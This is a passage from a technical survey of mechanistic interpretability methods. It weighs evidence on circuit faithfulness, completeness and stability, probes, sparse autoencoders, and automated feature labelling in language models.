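- Minimality: removing any connection should change the score more than removing a useless one typically does. To get useless connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed pieces of those.

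Six circuits were each put through three tests. The two from compiled networks passed all three. In very small transformers, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three tests, as did the circuit that makes the same model complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

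These are harsh standards, and the equivalence test is rather odd. It counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit would fail if it always scored 0.01 below the model, but pass if it scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing is also weak evidence for equivalence and independence, because a test can miss a real difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often theirs would.

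Their more lenient tests are fairer. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, so it is clearly not an arbitrary piece of the network. But the researchers could delete about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the other GPT-2 circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The indirect object circuit passed Wang and colleagues' test of minimality but failed Shi and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the tests treat redundancy differently. Wang and colleagues let a head pass if removing it mattered once other heads had been removed, so two heads that did the same job could both pass. Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so a connection with a backup appeared unnecessary.

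### A circuit for learning from examples

Larger models and less tidy behaviors make these problems worse. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a circuit in three models with three to four billion parameters each. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. In the paper's main test, the prompt contains up to twelve short sentences, each followed by a made-up label. Complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". The model then has to label a new sentence at the end of the prompt. It could not have learned in training that "bar" means a complaint.

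In the account of Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, about 20 heads in the middle layers add the class of the preceding sentence at each label, so the position holds both a label and a class. At the end of the prompt, two heads write the class of the new sentence. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers then attend to the labels whose class matches and copy them. Later heads and MLP blocks turn the result into output scores. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress whichever label came last, which stops the model from repeating it.

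An attention head finds positions by their keys and copies their values, so on this account the class should be in the keys and the label in the values. Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other, in nats. A margin of two nats means the right label is about seven times as likely as the other. When they exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt, patching the values read by eight sharp readers moved the margin by −2.16, while patching the keys moved it by 0.56 in the wrong direction. When they instead gave one example a sentence of the opposite class, patching the keys moved the margin by −0.55 and patching the values moved it by only 0.10. Substituting a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect.

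In this experiment, patching the keys and values at the labels in every layer exactly reproduced the effect of exchanging the labels, −7.18 nats. Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts are identical except at the labels, so the result shows only that the code works.

They also proposed a formula for how much attention a reader gives to the matching labels. If n of the N labels match, it is

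share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R)

where L measures how strongly the head favors a match and R stands for everything else it might attend to, mainly the first token of the prompt, where readers put attention that they have no other use for. With both constants fitted on prompts with twelve examples, the formula was within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads. It also predicted prompts with one example per class fairly well, with a median error of 0.07. On prompts with eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15, and the predictions were nearly always too high. One head gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine, so extra matches mostly divided a fixed share. As with the Hodgkin and Huxley equations, a good fit had not shown what the constants stood for.

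No single reader is necessary. Ablating the most important one reduced performance by 0.09 nats. Ablating 20 together reduced it by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers had no noticeable effect. Gao and Gao had chosen the 20 readers using other prompts, so this is good evidence that the group contributes to the behavior. The group also passed a kind of stimulation experiment, in which copying the 20 readers' outputs from a prompt with the opposite answer produced about 60% of the change that switching the whole prompt did.

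Removing one reader has little effect mainly because each contributes so little, so the comparison with kidneys doesn't quite fit the readers either. No head in the model directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. If small contributions were the only reason, amplifying a few readers should make up for removing the rest. Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 readers, which caused a loss of 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The ablated readers must carry information that these three lack, although an output several times its normal size also violates the matching condition.

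### Sixty-seven heads and a reference value

To test whether the named parts suffice, Gao and Gao kept 67 heads and the late MLP blocks and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the end of the prompt. At first they replaced each output with that head's average over ordinary text. Later they used the head's value on another prompt with the same two labels, and enlarged the set of kept heads to 79 and then to 189 after searching for parts they had missed. The table gives the resulting margins in nats for two kinds of made-up label.

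| Heads kept | Source of the other heads' values | Rare words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | – | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 67 named | ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| 67 random | ordinary text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| None | ordinary text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named | matched prompt | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| None | matched prompt | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named | matched prompt | 2.40 | 1.44 |

When the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages over ordinary text, keeping the 67 named heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none at all. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' actual outputs than averages over the test prompts were. Replacing about a thousand heads with them gave the late layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, and the test no longer separated good sets of heads from bad ones. The test therefore failed the matching condition, and its result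 is not evidence for or against the 67 heads.

Matched prompts do distinguish the sets. The 79 heads kept over half of the margin with rare words and about half with symbols, while 79 random heads did about as badly as the empty set. The sets compared differ somewhat, because the 67 heads have a score only for ordinary text. Still, the empty set fails under both kinds of value, while the named set fails under only one.

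Matching is easy to get wrong. In the first version of their ablation, Gao and Gao took replacement values from the next prompt in the stored sequence. That was often the same prompt with different labels, so the replacement values gave the supposedly ablated heads the right answer. Correcting this moved the result from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 nats below it.

The score for 189 heads is harder to interpret. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer reduces the margin. But for rare words the circuit's margin is 2.40 nats, more than twice the model's 1.14, because many of the omitted heads lower the margin. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the faithfulness gap is therefore 1.26 nats, larger than the gap of 0.95 for keeping no heads at all. The 189 heads may well explain why the model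 answers "foo" rather than "bar", but they do not explain the size of its margin.

The test also leaves everything before the end of the prompt unchanged, so it cannot show that the named heads are enough to store the classes. The evidence for that step comes from the patching experiments.

### What papers mean by completeness

Barez and colleagues observe in their survey that the field's standards are still evolving. For example, papers differ in how they define or test completeness, sometimes under another name, so the same circuit can count as complete by one paper's standard and incomplete by another's.

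| Source | A circuit is complete if | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the circuit and the model stay alike whichever of the circuit's heads one removes from both | components that run in every test, such as MLP blocks |
| Korznikov and colleagues; Khadka, as "necessity" | the behavior disappears when one ablates the circuit | parts that work only through the circuit |
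| Shi and colleagues, as "independence" | the rest of the model's score is unrelated to the full model's | parts that work only through the circuit |
| Gao and Gao | the circuit keeps the margin, and removing other heads costs little | heads that oppose the answer; earlier positions |
| Craver and Kaplan, as Salmon-completeness | the explanation has all and only the factors relevant to P rather than P′ | nothing, but no single experiment measures it |

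A circuit can pass a necessity test while missing part of the mechanism. Suppose an S-inhibition head guides a name mover head, there are no backup heads, and a proposed circuit contains only the name mover. Ablating the name mover ends the behavior, so the circuit gets a perfect necessity score despite omitting the S-inhibition head. Khadka's circuits for seven new behaviors did very well on this test, since ablating them left almost none of the behavior. Khadka also checked that random circuits of the same size were unfaithful and that the proposed circuits contained most of the heads earlier researchers had named. These checks are needed because the whole network would also pass the necessity test.

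The damage caused by ablating a circuit is a poor guide to the circuit's completeness for another reason. Shi and colleagues found that ablating the indirect object circuit with values from altered prompts did more harm than ablating the entire model in the same way.

Salmon-completeness combines what interpretability researchers measure separately as completeness and minimality. It also depends on a contrast, which a researcher can set by choosing an experiment's replacement values. If these come from sentences with three different names, the contrast is between preferring "Mary" and having no reason to prefer either name. A head that only signals that some name has occurred twice is relevant to that contrast. If the values come from the same sentence with Mary giving the drink, the contrast is between "Mary" and "John". Because a name occurs twice in both sentences, that head is irrelevant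 to this contrast, and a complete explanation should leave it out.

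## Whether circuits survive changes of prompt, seed and method

If certain heads make GPT-2 small predict "Mary" rather than "John", researchers should find the same heads whichever few hundred sentences they use. Several studies have therefore repeated circuit searches while changing something that shouldn't affect the result. They mostly compare circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 20 connections each, with 15 in common, score 15/25, or 0.6.

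### New samples and new settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. A researcher can measure a connection's exact effect on a single prompt by patching it. To find a circuit for a whole task, a program averages these effects over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest averages. A different sample of prompts gives different averages, so a connection just above the cutoff in one sample may fall below it in another.

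A connection's effect varies a lot across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often close to half the mean. For gradient-based estimates, which most quick methods use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and completing a date with a later year. To imitate the effect of sampling, they made 100 new datasets from each original by picking prompts at random with repeats allowed (a "bootstrap"), then searched for a circuit using each new dataset. The average Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, was 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means that they share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 for fresh prompts from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrases.

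Oddly, circuits agree more across fresh prompts than across bootstrap samples of the original ones. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. The figure for paraphrases also leaves out subject–verb agreement, because those prompts were too simple to paraphrase. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average agreement under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

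Changing the settings of the search could change the circuit more. On the task with years, seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama produced seven circuits. Six were about equally good, each disagreeing with the model on about 20% of prompts, but one of these six had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. On the other two tasks, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this bad don't reproduce the behavior, so their instability is evidence about the search and not about the model's mechanism.

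In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale searched for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices together: the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of replacement values, the score, the size cutoff, the prompt template and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest no circuit met the cutoff. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04.

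Mahale asked whether two competent auditors would file the same explanation under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. A program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly lies in. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement, for 41% of circuits, placed the behavior in early layers and many components. The next, for 28%, placed it in late layers and few components. Requiring everyone to use the same score lowered the disagreement only to 59%.

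Much of this variation comes from size, because the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described runs from duplicate token heads, one of them in the first layer, to name movers near the end of the model. A small circuit may include only the last steps and a large one nearly all of them, so "early" and "late" could both be partial descriptions of one chain. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the layers still differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits found by the searches therefore agree more often than random circuits do, but not reliably enough for an auditor to report where the behavior lies.

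### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits worked in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to answer "D". The rule is the same however common the tokens are. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training text, from rare to common, plus a mixture of all four. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, one for each of three samples per condition in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

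In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39, so nearly all the variation came from the search rather than from word frequency.

They then tested what the differing connections do. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose. Connections specialized for rare words should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and by 0.73 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 0.01. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone matched the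 full circuits almost exactly, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too noisy to use.

A test that finds no difference is only useful if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21 in these models, and the additions for one rule did not help on the other. This is good evidence that the transfer test works, at least in very small models.

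They also swapped the whole residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because they report the result for the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. At the last layer, the vector at that position determines the output, so copying it would transfer the answer regardless of the mechanism that produced it.

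Circuits found with common and rarer words are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The smaller circuits for common words seem to lack connections needed for rare ones.

### Opposite verdicts on interchangeability

Mahale considers the possibility that the searches just return different versions of one mechanism and rejects it. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two circuits succeed on the same prompts:

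kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the agreement expected by chance (kappa = 0.015).

The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, without correcting for chance. In their four larger models, the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.96² + 0.04², or 92%, of examples. At 88% accuracy, they would agree on 79%. The observed agreement is about what unrelated errors would produce, and correcting for chance might make these circuits look almost as independent as Mahale's. The case for a single copying mechanism therefore has to rest on the transfer tests rather than on these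 agreement figures.

A low kappa is not strong evidence of different mechanisms either. When two circuits are accurate, kappa mostly reflects whether they fail on the same few prompts, and these failures may depend on which minor connections each search happened to drop. When two circuits are inaccurate, kappa means very little, because neither circuit does the task well. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, roughly the same as guessing between two names. The copying circuits, by contrast, kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

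The studies also varied different things. The copying study changed the words but kept one search method and one cutoff per model. Mahale changed the type of ablation and the source of replacement values, which can change the contrast a circuit is supposed to explain.

These differences in measure, quality and design could account for most of the disagreement. The task may also matter, since neither study used the other's task and indirect object identification is known for its backup heads, although the copying result largely held on subject–verb agreement. A natural next step would be to run the transfer test on the more accurate of Mahale's circuits. If the connections unique to one circuit improve the others' shared core as much as their own unique connections do, the low kappa would be no reason to think that the mechanisms differ.

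### Every subset of twelve neurons

Parts can also be replaceable because many small contributions add up. An essay by the company Goodfire described 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B whose removal made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used smaller models and different neurons to ask how many neurons such an effect needs.

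Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on ten or eleven two-step questions each. For example, to answer who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz used a search to pick 12 MLP neurons, then replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, on 28 of the 32 questions. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

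Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Simple addition could produce two separate subsets of neurons that each reverse the model's preference. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference by 0.5 logits. If the model prefers the right answer by 2 logits, any five neurons will reverse that, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If it prefers the right answer by 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, though subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their members. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the preference was below 4 logits, but for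 only 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. Still, the separate subsets look more like different parts of one sum than like separate mechanisms.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that passed every ordinary check but showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital by 27%, and the effect was nearly the same on new questions. Zeroing random neurons had no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because those values hardly differed from question to question. The neurons support answering in general, rather than the choice of a specific city. A result can therefore be very stable without identifying what determines the answer.

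### Certified circuits and proved circuits

Some researchers have tried to guarantee stability. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an ordinary search on 1,000 thinned-out copies of a dataset, from which a program has deleted each example with probability p. They keep a component only if it belongs to the circuit in more than a fraction τ of such runs. The certificate then covers r changes to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one example:

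r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With the paper's usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and r reached 59 on those.

The formula holds because, with probability pʳ, the program deletes all r changed examples and the search runs on the same data as before. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. A share that was above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

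However, one half is a lower threshold than τ. Suppose a search includes a certain component unless one misleading picture is in the dataset. Without the picture, the component appears in every run. If someone swaps the picture in, the component appears only in the 60% of runs where the program deletes that picture, so it no longer meets the 95% requirement. The formula therefore guarantees only that a component stays in most runs, whereas Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit itself stays the same.

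In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for three language tasks were as accurate as ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In the image network ResNet-101, they were also more accurate, scoring 95% against 83% on standard photographs. But each circuit is scored only on pictures of the class it is for, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score. On one set of difficult photographs, the whole network was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94%, so the circuits do not explain why the network gets those pictures wrong.

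Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee that a given circuit stays faithful over a region of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any image within a small distance of the original images. A similar proof covers every value that the parts of the network omitted from the circuit could take on such images.

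Circuits that an ordinary search found by checking sample images met this standard in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits always met it and were only slightly larger. But on the CIFAR-10 dataset, finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for an ordinary one. The networks were also small, with between 8 and 72 neurons or filters to choose from, and each circuit covered the surroundings of only three images. Current verification programs are far from being able to handle a large language model.

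More than one circuit can provably match a network on every input, even if circuits with unnecessary parts are ruled out. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One part of the network computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", and combining these with another XOR also gives x₂. Both the direct circuit and the XOR circuit are correct for every input, and neither has an unnecessary part.

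### Noise, another question or a more abstract mechanism

Circuits that differ sometimes share a more abstract mechanism. Because one can always suggest this, the proposed mechanism must have steps of its own that someone can test. For example, all circuits that output "D" given "A B C D … A B C" fit the description "copies the token that came next", but that only restates the behavior.

The copying circuits meet this requirement fairly well. On the usual account, induction heads use information from previous token heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, then copy the token that followed it. Heads of both kinds were concentrated in the connections that all conditions shared. In the largest model, those connections included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction. The two-step account can be correct for all these circuits even though their connections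 differ, but it can't be used to predict which connections the model doesn't need.

When circuits vary and don't reproduce the behavior, as with the tiny circuits in Llama and the ten-connection circuits in GPT-2 small, the variation suggests that the search has found no mechanism. Variation is also a bad sign when the circuits work on the prompts used to find them but share no core that works on new prompts. If the circuits differ because researchers used different ablations, the researchers may have been asking different questions, so the variation need not be due to noise or abstraction.

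Sun and Toneva's method for comparing networks without naming their algorithm could help to test claims of a shared mechanism. If f is the proportion of comparisons in which a model's activations are closer to those of its own altered version than to those of the other model, the score is

1 − |2f − 1|

The score is therefore about 1 when neither is consistently closer, and 0 when the altered version always is.

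They applied this to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.9 billion parameters. Pairs of models from different families scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to a model more than ten times its size.

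However, the two families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less similar for reasons unrelated to this task. The method also depends on circuit discovery, because Sun and Toneva created the altered versions by changing only components outside the circuits that other researchers had published. If those circuits left out part of the mechanism, some altered versions may no longer use the original algorithm.

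## What features found in activations establish

Attention heads and neurons are convenient units for a circuit because they are easy to list, but a network's computation doesn't necessarily divide along those lines, so many researchers work with features instead. Someone who says "this model has a refusal feature" may be making any of four claims, which are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
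|---|---|
| People can decode the information from the activations | A simple model reads it off on new inputs, and does worse on a comparison such as an untrained network |
| The network uses the information | Changing the information, and as little else as possible, changes the output in the expected way |
| The named feature is a working part | Inhibiting, stimulating and recording the feature within its normal range gives results that fit the named job and not its rivals |
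| This set of features is the right way to divide the network | Other training runs and dictionary sizes lead to the same set, or there is some other reason to prefer it |

None of these claims follows from the one above it.

### What a probe can show

A common tool for decoding is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some layer holds information about whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The researcher saves the layer's activation vector h for many prompts, notes which prompts the chatbot refused, and trains a list of weights w and a constant b so that

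P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the refused prompts and low for the others. The chatbot's own weights don't change. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, people can decode refusal from that layer. According to Barez and colleagues, studies of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract sentence length, syntactic categories and semantic roles.

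Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The subspace patching illusion depended on a direction that tracks a feature but that no later component reads, and a probe on that direction would be perfectly accurate. Joshi and colleagues point out that earlier layers may also encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the model's refusal. For instance, the layer might encode that a prompt mentions weapons, while the decision to refuse reaches the output by another route.

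Decoding information from a network or a brain doesn't establish that the information affects behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and in which a probe's accuracy didn't track how much the property mattered to the model's behavior. In people, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the viewer's visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the viewer will categorize the object.

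To show that a network uses information found in its activations, a researcher has to remove or change that information and see what happens downstream. Even that doesn't establish what the part carrying the information does. When neuroscientists suddenly silenced a region of the zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing broke down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovered. The first experiment alone would have suggested a larger role for the region than it has, because, as Hu and colleagues explain, sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream.

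### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

With a probe, somebody has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than x and has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, giving that feature's strength. The function σ makes most of the entries zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

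loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and S(f), often the sum of the entries of f, is a charge for having features active. The constant λ sets the price. A popular variant called TopK has no charge and simply keeps the k largest entries. (Some versions add a term that revives features that have stopped activating.)

This loss doesn't depend on what the network's later layers do with x, so training can produce features that the network doesn't use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for every combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the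 two separate features add 2 to the penalty, while a single "blue square" feature adds √2, or about 1.4. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the loss is lower with the combinations, even if the network always handles color and shape separately.

A similar incentive produces absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The penalty is lower if the "lion" feature also covers the initial letter and the general feature does not activate on that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that for such nested features, more absorption always lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction perfect. The general feature then has exceptions that its label does not indicate.

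### How much survives the reconstruction

To find out whether x̂ keeps what the network needs, researchers replace x with x̂ during a run and measure the error in the network's predictions. They compare this with the damage from replacing x with zeros:

loss recovered = (L_zeros − L_reconstruction) / (L_zeros − L_normal)

For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues report 91.5% for a dictionary of 768 features and 94.2% for one of 1,536. These figures fall to 87.6% and 91.5% when the baseline is average activations instead of zeros.

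These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because they are measured against the loss when a whole layer of the residual stream is set to zero, which is very destructive. Suppose the loss is normally 3 nats and rises to 10 when the layer is zeroed. Recovering 94.2% of that increase leaves a loss of about 3.4, so the network typically gives the correct next token only two thirds of the probability it normally would. An explanation in terms of the features leaves out whatever caused that difference.

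Lower reconstruction error is also weak evidence of better features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the error falls steadily as researchers use more computation, but warns against using it to compare dictionaries of different sizes, since a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) directly tested how reconstruction error relates to recovery of the true features. They made artificial activations in a 100-dimensional space by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a fixed set of 3,200. Then they trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 features each. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one recovered only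 3. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test may be harsher than conditions in real models, because random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in the 2,304 dimensions of a model like Gemma-2-2B. Still, it shows that a set of mostly wrong features can produce a respectable reconstruction.

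### Automatic labels

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so language models write the labels. In Korznikov and colleagues' method, a program collects up to 15 passages on which a feature is most active, and GPT-4o-mini writes a short label describing what they have in common. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini is then given only the label and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the share of passages this second copy classifies correctly.

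A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, at least on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In ordinary text, where active passages are rarer, a passage that fits the label is less likely to activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 200, and its label is right for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. Out of 2,000 passages, the label fits 9 of the 10 active ones and 199 of the inactive ones. About 96% of the passages that fit the label would not activate the feature.

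Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good labels require a trained network. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In one kind of copy, even the token vectors were random. As a control, they used a trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. They scored labels for 100 features per autoencoder by asking a language model whether the tokens highlighted in a passage fit the label.

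The scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. Features in a random network can be labeled accurately because they can reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. For example, the word "percent" still has its own consistent vector, and the layers scramble it in a consistent way, so a feature can pick it out, and "the word percent" describes that feature well.

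Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activate a feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few. They conclude only that label scores can't show that autoencoders find something in trained networks, not that autoencoders find nothing there.

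Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the network and crippled the autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, they fixed either the features' directions or the weights that decide when features activate at random values, or they let the directions move only slightly from a random start. Their main comparisons came out as follows:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
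| Reading a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results are less damning than the table suggests. Directions that could change "slightly" had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting direction, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that has turned that far can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it was originally perpendicular to, so these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. With fully frozen directions, the score for editing facts dropped to around 0.6, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder. The experiment shows that large changes to a dictionary barely affect its scores on the usual tests, but not that trained directions are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of the tests rather than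 a verdict on the method.

### Whether a label is a placeholder

A feature label is somewhat more informative than the filler terms Craver warned about, because it makes a checkable claim about when the feature is active. But "refusal feature" sounds like a description of what the feature does, and researchers assign the label without testing that. A mechanism sketch that includes the label still lacks the components that write the feature and those that read it. Researchers try to identify these components by building graphs of features.

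A label can also be wrong about what activates a neuron. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training text includes male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" is active for every doctor. It could be responding to the profession, which would make the model biased, or to the person being male, which would not. Both labels score equally well on such text, so only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can tell them apart.

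### Other seeds and other sizes

If a dictionary lists the network's real parts, training a second dictionary on the same network should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it both had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

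Some of the features that didn't recur were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its best match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 runs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features and comparing features only by their decoder directions. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable ones, reappeared in at most 5%. With longer training, the unstable share leveled off at about 8%. Removing a set of stable features harmed the network's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for unstable features being active less often.

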